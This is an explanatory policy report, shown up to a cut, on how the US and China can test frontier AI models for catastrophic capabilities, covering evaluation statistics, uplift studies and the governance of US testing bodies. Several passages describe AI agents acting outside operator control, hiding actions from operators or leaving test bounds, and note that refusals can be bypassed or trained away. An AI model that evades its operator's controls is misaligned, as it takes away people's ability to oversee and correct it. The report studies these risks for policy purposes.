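# State capacity for frontier model evaluation in China and the United States

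## What does a state need in order to test a frontier model for catastrophic capabilities?

Frontier model evaluation is the testing of the most advanced general-purpose AI models to find out what they can do, especially whether they could contribute to mass harm. Developers test their own models before release. A government that does not want to rely on developers' results needs people who can run such tests themselves, or at least check the developers' tests. The United States and China, home to the leading developers, both have public bodies that could do this work. State capacity is a government's practical ability to do it, which requires a legal mandate, skilled staff, money, facilities, access to the models, and influence over what happens after the results come in.

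A frontier model is one at or near the highest level of capability of its time, so the label moves on every few months. The capabilities that count as catastrophic fall into three main groups. A model might help someone make a biological or chemical weapon who could not have made one alone. It might find and exploit software flaws well enough to support a major cyberattack. Or it might act outside human control. For this last danger NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) gives a working definition: an AI agent, meaning a model with tools that let it act on its own, takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's controls. (The three agencies are the US standards agency, the US signals intelligence agency and the US civilian cyber defence agency. Their recent documents use "super intelligence", or SI, for systems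 that most other sources call AI.)

### Ability and acceptability

A capability evaluation measures what a model can do, whether or not it normally does it. Much of what governments and companies call safety testing instead measures a model's propensity to cause harm, which is how Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) uses the term "safety evaluation". Such tests check whether the model does the right thing when given a certain input, and they include tests for offensive or politically unacceptable content.

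A government can test hundreds of models for forbidden content without learning whether they have catastrophic capabilities. A model that declines a request for help with a toxin passes a content test, but it may still have the relevant knowledge. Someone could then get at that knowledge by finding a way round the refusal, or by downloading an open-weight model (one whose parameters are public) and training the refusal away. The two kinds of test also need different people and resources. Content testing needs a list of forbidden subjects, a large supply of prompts and graders who know the rules. Testing whether a model can break into a hospital's network needs security engineers and a replica network for the model to attack.

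Loss of control requires an agent that can evade its operator and is disposed to try, so testers need evidence of both the capability and the disposition.

### One evaluation from start to finish

Suppose a government wants to know whether a new model would help a small criminal group break into company networks. Its testers begin with a threat model, a description of who would do the harm, with what resources and by what steps. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends a general procedure in which evaluators first fix the purpose of the evaluation, then define precisely what they are measuring, and measure its components separately. The paper comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of government testing bodies whose ten members include the United States and Britain but not China. For the criminal group's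 attack, the components might be finding a weakness, getting in, and moving from one machine to the next.

The state next needs a set of tasks, such as 40 simulated break-ins. The tasks should vary so that one quirk does not affect all of them, and they should not be so easy or so hard that every model scores alike. They should also be new to the model, because a high score may reflect memory if the solutions were in its training data.

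The testers then need access to the model. An ordinary customer account may have filters that block the requests they want to try. It is better to give them an unfiltered version before release, when a bad result can still affect the release.

Once testers have access, they turn to elicitation, which means drawing out a model's full ability with better prompts, tools, more computing time and repeated attempts. Poor elicitation makes a dangerous model look harmless. The network also warns of the opposite error, tuning methods so closely to a test that the score no longer reflects how the model performs outside it, and asks testers to document each change and its effect.

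The number of attempts a tester allows can by itself change the conclusion about whether a model can do a task. If a model has a 10% chance of completing a task on each independent attempt, it will probably fail a test that allows one attempt, but it has about a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of succeeding at least once in ten. More attempts don't always help, because a 10% average success rate over 40 tasks might mean that the model always solves four of them and never solves the other 36. How many attempts are realistic depends on the threat model. An attacker can retry a software exploit within minutes and see at once whether it worked, while a failed laboratory procedure may use up days of work and materials.

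A raw score means little without a baseline. To get one, testers might give the same tasks to professional security engineers, to novices or to an older model whose real-world effects they already know. The network adds that the baseline must also be statistically sound, which requires more than a handful of volunteers.

The testers then compare the result with a threshold, which they should fix beforehand. Suppose the government has decided that a model able to solve more than 60% of such tasks needs stronger safeguards, and the model solves 20 of the 40, or 50%. That score is below the threshold, but the 40 tasks represent a far larger number of networks that criminals might attack. As an estimate of the success rate across all those networks, the score has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 40), or about 8 percentage points. The 95% interval extends roughly two standard errors either way,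 from about 35% to 65%, so the true rate may well be above the threshold. With 160 tasks and the same score, the interval would shrink to about 42% to 58%, entirely below the threshold. Executive Gov reported that NIST's statisticians also distinguish accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy across the wider population of similar questions, and that the two need different calculations.

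The small sample makes comparisons between models even less reliable. If an older model solved 14 of the 40 tasks, the 15-point gap would not clearly show that it was weaker, because the standard error on that gap is about 11 points if the two scores are treated as independent.

Finally, the state needs to report its results in enough detail for others to judge its claims. In *What Did We Actually Measure?* (2026), Steph Batalis, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, proposes that readers ask what the evaluators measured and which claims those measurements support. The second question has often been hard to answer from developers' reports. According to *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), by Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, no developer's model report had fully met the criteria of *STREAM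 (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations. Governments face an extra difficulty because a full account of a weapons test may itself be hazardous and will spoil the tasks for the next model. They can publish the method and the verdict and withhold the tasks, but outsiders then have to take more on trust.

### Question sets, agent tasks and uplift studies

Question sets, or benchmarks, are the cheapest kind of test. Specialists write the questions once, a few engineers run them on each new model, and software, often another language model, grades the answers. Someone must still check a sample of the grades against human judgement. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which accompanied a draft guide in January 2026, recommends such tests particularly to organisations short of time, expertise or resources, but adds that they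 cannot meet every objective. One reason, according to the network, is that automation biases evaluators towards whatever a machine can score, which may be a poor proxy for the danger.

Question sets need to be kept secret. In a separate testing programme on scientific and public-safety tasks, NIST withholds the test data from developers so that it cannot leak into training, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*. Gathering fresh material takes a lot of work. Turner's *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) reports that OpenAI collected 21 unpublished experimental results from seven academics for one biology test of its GPT-6.2 model. A government can also have others write the questions. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that Scale AI and the US testing centre together produced a chemistry-risk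 benchmark for government agencies.

Agent tasks come closer to real use. The model receives a goal, tools and an environment to act in, such as a replica network or a simulated laboratory, and works through many steps. Engineers have to build that environment and the software that connects the model to it. Computing costs rise quickly, since ten attempts at each of 40 tasks make 400 runs, and a single run can be long.

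A state that wants to test the most capable agents needs secure facilities as well as skilled testers, because an agent running long tasks may leave the bounds of the test. *Key Practices* addresses incidents during both evaluation and training. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend technical controls, monitoring systems that are themselves secure, a way to shut the activity down, and notifying the government if something goes wrong.

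An uplift study measures what people do with the model's help, which neither of the other two kinds of test does. People attempt a difficult task with and without the model, and the uplift is the difference between their results. These studies require participants, expert graders, ethical and safety oversight and, if the task is physical, a laboratory. They matter more as question sets become less able to distinguish between strong models.

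### What a sound uplift study requires

Official guidance on uplift studies is still in draft. NIST opened *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (SP 2400-801) for public comment on 24 November 2026, with a deadline of 22 February 2027. Recent uplift studies already show what running one involves.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial with hands-on laboratory work. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet without AI models or the internet plus the leading models of mid-2025, with the safety filters off. Participants worked alone in a biosafety level 2 laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, on harmless stand-ins for the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers registered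 their main outcome in advance, and the assessors did not know which group each participant was in.

Each of these features rules out another explanation for the result. Random assignment prevents the more able participants from ending up in one group. The internet-only group shows how much participants could have done without the model. Blind assessment keeps graders' expectations from affecting the scores, and registration stops researchers from afterwards choosing whichever outcome looks best.

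Even so, the trial left the main question partly open. Four of 77 participants with AI completed the core sequence (5.2%), against five of 76 without it (6.6%). With so few successes, the data are consistent with AI doing anything from cutting the completion rate to about a quarter to raising it 2.6-fold. Participants with AI got further through most of the intermediate steps. By the usual formula, a trial would need about 350 people in each group to reliably tell a completion rate of 12% from one of 6%, more than four times as many as Hong and colleagues had. Their trial already took up to 24,000 hours of participants' time.

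Written plans are cheaper to test. Gupta and colleagues, from Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights, had non-experts draft plans for attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and had experts grade them without knowing who had used the model. Their framework specifies choices that other studies leave vague. It sets a minimum and a maximum level of training for participants, limits the scenarios to attacks meant to cause at least 100 casualties, and fixes the rule for "material" uplift beforehand. One group planned with the model from the start, while another planned without it and revised with it the next day. No group revised its plans without the model, so a second day of thought could account for part of any gain from revision. A better written plan also doesn't prove that its author could carry it out.

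*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), which piloted a laboratory protocol, concludes that formal hypothesis testing makes no sense for uplift studies. It recommends describing how AI changes people's behaviour instead, because regulators do not face a single go or no-go decision. This advice suits research into how uplift happens, but it is much less suited to a government that means to set conditions on a release. At least one developer, Amazon, has used its uplift results in decisions about safeguards and deployment.

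Test results also go out of date. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) reviewed the transcripts of the 153-person trial and found that the models had frequently given wrong advice, for example on which DNA fragments to use. Models from 2026 gave more accurate answers. The trial ended in August 2025 and its results appeared in February 2026, so a government that ran one such study and then disbanded the team would soon have results only for obsolete models.

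### Six yardsticks and the bodies they apply to

These demands yield six yardsticks for comparing the American and Chinese bodies.

- Mandate: whether law or an official order charges the body with testing for catastrophic capabilities, and who can redirect it.
- Staff and money: how many specialists it has in biology, chemistry, cybersecurity and machine learning, and whether its budget covers computing, laboratories and outside contracts.
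- Access: which models it can test, whether before or after release, and with or without safety filters.
- Methods: whether it relies on question sets or also runs agent tasks and uplift studies, and how seriously it takes elicitation.
- Publication: whether outsiders can see what it measured and check the conclusion. Secret work may be excellent, but it earns little credit on this count.
- Influence on decisions: whether a bad result can delay a release, change it or stop it.

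In the United States, the main civilian tester is a centre within NIST, part of the Commerce Department. It was called the AI Safety Institute until June 2025, then the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and since autumn 2026 it has been the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The National Security Agency (NSA), which also defends sensitive government networks, has its own Super Intelligence Security Center.

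China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network of existing institutions that appeared in February 2025. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) is a research institute under the industry ministry. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research laboratory, both builds models and tests models for frontier risks. Public-facing generative AI services must register with regulators before launch, a process known as filing that includes a security assessment. This report uses Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) as an outside benchmark for size and output.

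## What is the US testing centre charged to do, and who directs it?

The US centre has had three names in three years. It has always been part of NIST and has never had its own statute, so the Commerce Secretary and the White House have been able to change its name, tasks and leadership without asking Congress.

### From AI Safety Institute to CAISI

The Biden administration announced the AI Safety Institute on 1 November 2023, two days after President Biden signed an executive order on AI. The order told NIST to write guidance on evaluating AI, particularly in cybersecurity and biosecurity. The Commerce Department, not the order, created the institute to help with that work. The order (Federal Register, 2023) also defined a class of powerful models by three dangers: help with weapons of mass destruction, powerful cyberattacks, and evasion of human control. Developers of these models had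 to report their safety test results to the government.

The Commerce Department's announcement gave the institute a broad brief to help develop standards for safety, security and testing, work on ways to authenticate AI-generated content, and give researchers places to test for new risks and known harms. A more specific national security memorandum of October 2024 made the institute the government's main contact with developers for voluntary testing before and after release. Biden also asked for tests of whether models could aid cyberattacks, speed up work on biological or chemical weapons, carry out malicious actions autonomously, or automate the building of other models with these capabilities.

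President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day in office, 20 January 2025, which ended the reporting duty. Three days later he signed his own AI order. It required officials to review what agencies had done under the old order and gave them 180 days to write an AI action plan (Federal Register, 2025).

The institute survived, but on 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that he was turning it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that others had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation, and said the new centre would support American innovation while checking that commercial systems stayed secure.

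### The order behind the third name

CAISI became CAISSI as a result of a government-wide change in terminology. In September 2026 Trump told the UN General Assembly that "artificial" made the technology sound fake. He then asked his followers on Truth Social, his social media platform, to choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence". As Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*, "super intelligence" won 65% of more than 50,000 votes, and Trump's order to agencies cites no other consultation.

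Trump signed Executive Order 14434 on 29 September 2026. The order, which the White House published as *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), requires federal agencies to use "super intelligence" or "SI" in their letters, websites, reports and policy documents.

The order did not change what the centre tests. It uses "SI" for whatever an existing statute defines as AI, roughly a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions to meet objectives people have set. The law firm Wiley Rein, in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026), notes that existing laws, regulations, contracts and grants keep their old wording unless amended. The definition could change, because Trump also gave his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days (until 28 November) to draft a new one for Congress.

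The centre took its new name within two weeks of the order. On 30 September, NIST revised its topic page *Super intelligence*, which dates from 2017, and Reuters was using "CAISSI" by 12 October. Work from before the change still carries the earlier name. In early December, Giella (2026) reported in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that some federal agencies were still writing "AI".

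### What each version of the centre was told to do

The table compares the centre's tasks under its three names. The first column combines the 2023 announcement with the 2024 memorandum, the second follows Lutnick's statement, and the third follows the list on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page.

| Task | AI Safety Institute, 2023–24 | CAISI, June 2025 | CAISSI, autumn 2026 |
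|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary testing with developers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tests for cyber, biological and chemical risks | Yes | Yes, unclassified | Yes, unclassified |
| Tests for loss of control | Yes, as autonomous malicious behaviour | Not named | Not named |
| Authentication of AI-generated content | Yes | Not named | Not named |
| Assessment of adversaries' models | Not named | Yes | Yes |
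| Resistance to foreign regulation | Not named | Yes | Yes |

The last two columns match because the 2026 renaming did not change the mandate. The main change came in June 2025, though the core of the testing work carried over. Lutnick kept the centre as industry's main point of contact in government, a role it had under Biden's memorandum. He also kept the voluntary agreements and the focus on cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons.

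The centre leads only unclassified evaluations. It coordinates with the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and with the intelligence agencies on methods and tests. Its guidelines and standards are voluntary.

Two of the six current tasks concern foreign systems. One is to assess what American and adversary models can do, how widely foreign models are spreading, and how the international competition stands. The other is to look for security flaws, malign foreign influence and backdoors (hidden ways to make a system misbehave) in adversaries' models. The centre has, for example, assessed GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June 2026. Studies like this can uncover dangers, especially if American companies are adopting the model. They are also partly intelligence about a competitor, and they take time that the centre could spend testing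 the strongest American models.

The centre's instruction on foreign regulation is in tension with its other tasks. In November 2024 the AI Safety Institute hosted the first meeting of what is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in San Francisco. But the centre's written task abroad is to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology and to help ensure American dominance of international standards. If the centre published a finding that an American model was dangerous, it would give foreign regulators an argument for the rules it is supposed to oppose. The mandate does not specify which task takes priority.

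The centre's name no longer includes the word "safety", and the word appears in none of its six tasks, which refer to security instead. The change makes little practical difference to testing whether a model can help build a chemical weapon, but it matters more for harms that involve no attacker.

### Is loss of control part of the job?

President Biden's 2023 order described models that might evade human control, and in a 2024 memorandum he asked the institute to test for autonomous malicious behaviour. Neither concern appears in the June 2025 list of the centre's duties or in the current one.

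The current wording leaves room for such tests. The centre is to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", and "such as" means the list is not complete. Its task of assessing the capabilities of American systems is broad enough to include a model's ability to escape supervision. The one clause that mentions "covert, malicious behavior" applies only to adversaries' systems, so testing whether an American model hides its actions from its operator would have to fall under one of the more general tasks.

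"Demonstrable" is open to interpretation. In June 2025 a sceptical official could have used it to exclude loss of control as speculative. That is harder after a year of mounting reports of what the Associated Press called "out-of-control artificial intelligence agents".

Other parts of the administration's policy do address loss of control. The AI action plan of July 2025 called for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to lead a research programme on controlling AI systems in collaboration with CAISI. NIST also worked with the NSA and CISA on the 2026 guidance about loss-of-control incidents. But testing for loss of control is not one of CAISI's named duties, so a director short of staff could drop it without disobeying anyone.

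### No statute and no power to compel

No law sets out what the centre must do, who should run it or when its head can be dismissed, although NIST has a founding statute and Congress funds the centre each year. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, written in mid-2026 when the centre still had its old name, describes the centre's duties as uncodified. They include managing agreements with developers, testing foreign models and, at least in theory, coordinating other agencies on AI risks. Nobody in the federal government or at the leading companies has a legal duty to listen to the centre.

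Developers give the centre access to their models under voluntary agreements. If a company withholds a model or sends it too late for a proper test, the centre can complain or ask someone with more power to step in, but it cannot demand the model or fine the company. The reporting duty in Biden's order was the closest the federal government had come to compelling developers to share test results, but it depended on a president keeping the order in force.

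ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), an Associated Press story, compares the centre with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which crash-tests cars, publishes the data and prescribes national standards. The centre, by contrast, issues guidelines that are not binding.

The White House can still give the centre a part in its own procedures. Reuters says the centre has a role in the administration's framework for testing frontier models before deployment, and *Executive Order 14409* (2026), published in the Federal Register, is Trump's June order on models with advanced cyber capabilities. But an executive order cannot give the centre powers over companies that Congress has not granted. Some members of Congress have drafted bills to write the centre's duties into law. Until one passes, a future Commerce Secretary could rewrite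 the mandate as easily as Lutnick did.

### Who has run the centre in 2026

The centre's director formally answers to the director of NIST, who answers to the Commerce Secretary, who answers to the president. But the White House intervened early in the year, and its role has grown since.

In April 2026 Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became head of the centre. The White House removed him after four days. According to Transformer, one reason was the administration's hostility towards Anthropic. Anthropic was then a leading developer whose models the centre might have to test, so a concern about a conflict of interest would have been understandable, but any such conflict was obvious before he took the job. The dismissal showed that the White House could overrule the Commerce Department on who led the centre.

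Chris Fall then took over. By mid-2026 he was holding technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials about Mythos, one of the company's most capable models. Senior technical staff gave the centre some continuity. Paul Christiano, who once led work at OpenAI on aligning models with human intentions, was still its head of AI safety.

Lutnick had meanwhile invited two White House officials to co-manage the centre. They were Kratsios, who directs the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), relaying reporting by the news site The Information, dates the offer to about six months before October, around the time of Burns's removal. The account comes from a senior Commerce Department official. If it is right, the White House did not simply take the centre from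 an unwilling department.

In early October, Trump named Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, as his "AI czar" to coordinate federal efforts to keep the American lead in AI. He also announced a Super Intelligence Force after a meeting with the heads of the largest AI companies, as CBS News reported in *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). Clayton is one of the four officials who lead the force, but Kratsios and Cairncross are not. *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026) notes that the force has no statutory authority.

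According to a 12 October report, the administration planned to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House, where they would answer to Kratsios and Cairncross. The report did not name the officials, and neither the White House nor the Commerce Department was immediately available to Reuters for comment.

The Associated Press published its own account on 8 November, based on two former government officials who spoke anonymously. They described an informal arrangement in which the centre's officials had recently been asked to report to a White House office. The Associated Press did not say which office, or whether anyone had physically moved. The two reports agree that authority was shifting towards the White House, but neither specifies how many people this affects or what they need permission for. The White House did not answer the news agency's specific questions about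 the centre.

According to the same report, the centre had no permanent leader. Burns's replacement had resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST was also serving as the centre's acting director. The agency did not name the replacement, but the description fits Fall.

That left the senior staff with an acting director who also had a whole standards agency to run, and with a second line to the White House that no public document defined. Clayton had a coordinating role over both. If the centre's testers found that a new American model could carry out serious cyberattacks, they would presumably tell the acting director, Kratsios and Cairncross, but no published rule settles who could order more tests, warn other agencies or raise the finding with the company.

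### Coordination against independence

A White House official justified the move by telling The Information that problems in working with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring the centre's leaders closer to where the White House makes decisions on AI.

Events earlier in the year lend this some support. The officials who discussed the White House's first response to Mythos included Lutnick, Cairncross, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and several presidential aides. Transformer describes the centre as only peripherally involved in what followed, although it has some of the strongest technical talent in Washington. Testers who report directly to Cairncross might at least get their results to the people who decide. Some observers also told the Associated Press that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

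Critics worry that the White House will politicise technical judgements, and that officials will soften or hide findings to please the AI industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists argued for leaving such work to nonpartisan or bipartisan experts. There is no public evidence that anyone in the White House has altered a test result, but critics are concerned that nothing would prevent it, and that outsiders would find it hard to notice now that the centre has reportedly stopped publishing its assessments.

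Both sides may be making too much of the October move, because being part of the Commerce Department had not protected the centre's independence. The White House removed Burns in April, and the administration stopped the centre's publications in June, while its staff still formally answered to Commerce. Commerce is not neutral either, since its main purpose is to promote economic growth. Two people familiar with talks in the House Science Committee told Transformer that some lawmakers had for this reason considered moving the centre to the Department of Energy, War (the administration's name for Defense) or State.

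Such a transfer would put the centre under a department with more experience of security work, but a president can dismiss the leaders of those departments too. Protecting the centre's findings would require rules that apply whichever department it belongs to, such as a fixed term for the director or a duty to send results to Congress, and the centre has neither of these.

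## What do the NSA and other US security agencies test?

In spring 2026 the Commerce Department and the intelligence agencies disagreed over who should test new AI models, according to Washington Post reporting cited in Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026). President Trump largely settled the dispute on 2 June by signing Executive Order 14409. The order put security agencies in charge of measuring how well models can hack and gave NIST, the US centre's parent agency, only a consulting role.

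### What the order sets up

The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Department of Homeland Security's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to build a classified process for measuring models' "advanced cyber capabilities". They also had to set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (Axios, 2026) notes that the threshold is also secret.

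The order gives the NSA director a final decision but doesn't make clear what that decision covers. One sentence covers the benchmarks, the threshold and the sharing of results with developers and researchers "as appropriate". The next gives "such a determination" to the NSA director, who must consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and CISA. Grammatically, the determination is the choice of threshold. In *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order*, a commentary from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Rosen and O'Brien take it to include deciding which individual models are covered. In a June letter, the Office of Senator Budd (2026), a Republican, goes further and reads the order as letting the director decide when to share results. If this reading is right, the NSA could tell a developer that its model is covered without telling it how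 the model scored. The order provides no appeal under any of these readings.

Section 3(c) of the order also states that nothing in that section authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing a model. Defense One's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (2026) describes this as an explicit prohibition, but the clause establishes only that the section itself creates no licensing power. It does not change the government's other powers, such as export controls. A stronger order might not have survived in court. Collin Hogue-Spears of the software security firm Black Duck argued in SecureWorld's *Trump AI Executive Order Gives NSA Classified Role Over Frontier Models* that existing national security laws offer no obvious basis for making developers submit models.

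### The steps for a developer

A developer that takes part would go through roughly these steps:

1. While the model is still in development, the developer asks the government whether it qualifies as a covered frontier model.
2. The agencies run their classified benchmarks, and the NSA director decides.
3. If the model qualifies, the developer gives the government access for up to 30 days, under terms that protect its confidential information and intellectual property.
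4. The developer and the government choose "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, to receive the model early.
5. The developer releases the model to those partners, and later to the public.

Under the order, the 30 days run up to the model's release to "other trusted partners", though news reports often describe them as running up to public release. A developer that planned to give those partners a model on 1 March and launch it publicly on 1 April could give the government access from 30 January, two months before the launch. The order does not specify whether the agencies could continue testing in March.

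An earlier draft proposed a 90-day window. Trump called off its signing ceremony in May, saying he did not want to hinder the American lead over China. David Sacks, a White House AI adviser who reportedly led the opposition to the draft, welcomed the shorter window because it let companies comply without delaying releases, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026). The window therefore reflects companies' release schedules more than the time a thorough test takes. Theo Bearman, an expert quoted by Rosen and O'Brien, warns that outside evaluators working with developers have already struggled to reach firm conclusions in the time they had.

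Most of these steps are optional, but the NSA can benchmark a model and label it "covered" whether or not the developer cooperates. The order attaches no duties to that label, so it has little direct effect on the developer, but customers or foreign governments might react if they found out about it.

The order attaches no consequence to a bad result either. Its main purpose seems to be to let trusted partners use a powerful model to find and repair flaws in their own systems before attackers can use the same model. The order also had the Treasury set up a clearinghouse, later named Gold Eagle, to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of fixes. CISA's tasks include issuing binding instructions to civilian agencies on their cyber defence and helping hospitals, banks and local utilities get security tools.

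The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order relies on existing budgets and leaves unclear which organisations should do the technical work of building the benchmarks. It also identifies three ways the programme could miss a dangerous model: developers might decline to take part, the government might define covered models too narrowly, or the review might be too short.

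### An unpublished framework

On 3 August a White House official announced that the voluntary framework was complete and had met its 1 August deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The official did not explain how the government would report results or what metrics it would use (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*, Reuters).

The next day, officials briefed companies on the framework in Washington. Forlini (2026), in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, lists Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller firms among the attendees. Companies that weren't invited were not told what the framework contains, and neither were allied governments. Axios could not establish whether any foreign government might qualify as a trusted partner (*White House plans to keep AI framework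 under wraps*, 2026).

The White House also told developers that day that the programme would not include open-weight models, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026). The government therefore loses early access to these models. The NSA can still test them after release, but a bad result would then come too late to keep the model from attackers.

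Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that litigates over executive power, filed a freedom-of-information request on 7 August and sued on 1 September. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) sets out the group's case that the executive branch is now choosing which companies can release products and which customers get them, with no oversight. That claim goes further than the order's text, which gives the government no power to block a release, but the group argues that no outsider can check whether the framework stays within the text.

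By 15 September the White House science office had already handed over 132 pages in response to the suit. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reported that nearly everything of substance was blacked out, except that Michael Kratsios, who runs the office, and Ethan Klein, the US chief technology officer, had taken part in the discussions. Five days earlier, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* had reported that the framework itself was still unpublished.

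Protect Democracy then narrowed its request to the framework, the terms for joining Gold Eagle, the documents naming trusted partners, and the legal basis for both programmes. On 30 October the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported in early November that the refusal came despite a September agreement between the two sides.

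The refusal included an index of the records, which is more informative than the redacted pages. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) gives the details:

- The framework is a seven-page document dated 31 July.
- A seven-page draft executive order from May covers the legal authority.
- The other 28 records, 46 pages in all, are messages to AI companies naming trusted partners cleared for early access to a covered model. They run from 25 June to 17 September.

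On 27 August the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said that his agency wanted access to "all the models", but Defense One could not tell from his remarks whether the programme was running. The index helps answer that question because it shows that officials had been clearing partners since June, five weeks before the deadline for setting the threshold. Either they treated some models as covered before the formal process was complete, or they applied the label retroactively. The index does not show how many models the NSA has tested or how they scored.

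The government's reason for withholding the partners' names is easier to accept than its reason for withholding the framework. It withheld the names partly because they come from companies' confidential customer lists, which is a normal reason for secrecy. For the framework, it cited national security, under an exemption that applies only to properly classified information. But in August a White House official had defended the decision not to publish by telling Axios that "Just because things are unclassified that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them". Rules on confidentiality and access would also reveal much less to an attacker than test tasks would. A court may still order the framework's release, but the tests would stay secret because Protect Democracy's request does not ask for the benchmarks.

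Critics of the secrecy come from both left and right. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called it "baffling" and objected to governing such an important technology by "secret, voluntary rules". The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) complained that outsiders would not know the criteria or the participants. Smaller companies worry that the secrecy puts them at a commercial disadvantage. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that the White House largely left open-source developers out of the preview, so the biggest companies could start preparing for the rules first.

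### What classification makes possible

Secrecy has advantages for testing cyber capabilities. The NSA knows how foreign governments attack American networks and can build tasks from methods that no public benchmark could include. Secrecy also helps keep those tasks out of training data, and attackers could use a published threshold to identify the models most useful to them.

Security agencies can also test models on real targets. In June a US official confirmed that Anthropic and American intelligence agencies had tried the company's Mythos model on highly sensitive government systems (Finley, 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*, Associated Press). The model found weaknesses within hours. Senator Mark Warner, citing the NSA director, had told a hearing that the tool "broke into almost all of our classified systems", but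 the official cautioned that finding a weakness that quickly did not mean the model could exploit it in the same time. The results are secret, so outsiders cannot tell which account is more accurate, and the difference matters a great deal for judging the danger.

Secrecy could also hide an outdated test. Constantin (2026), in *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests*, reported in July that models were becoming too capable for the benchmarks meant to measure their hacking skills. Outside researchers would soon notice if every new model scored near the top of a public benchmark, but the NSA would have to spot that problem in a secret benchmark itself.

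The NSA also has a stake in the results. Defense One, citing the New York Times, reported that the agency was using Mythos experimentally to test the defences of American military networks and to look for weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian ones. The agency's hacking experience makes it well placed to judge whether a model can hack. But early access to a covered model also gives it a new tool for its own operations, and outsiders cannot see how much of the 30 days it spends on testing.

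The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and judges models by it, with no outside expert to catch errors. It proposes bringing in federally funded research centres such as MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which have secure facilities and do not depend on AI developers for money. They could check the assessments without making them public, and the agencies would still make the final decision. An extra assessor would take up part of an already short window, but this seems a good compromise because it adds a second opinion while protecting secrets. The centres rely on the Defense Department for much of their work, so they would be more independent of the developers than of the NSA.

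Britain publishes more. On 1 December its AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) described a test on the institute's hardest simulated network, one of a series it built in consultation with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. Both OpenAI models broke into the network on every completed run with their cyber safeguards off, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. In July the United States released the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (NIST, 2026), a joint test of a Chinese model. These examples show that a government can publish a verdict on a model's hacking ability and a general description of the test. They don't prove that the NSA could publish its own tasks, which may rely on unpatched flaws.

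### The Energy Department, Homeland Security and TRAINS

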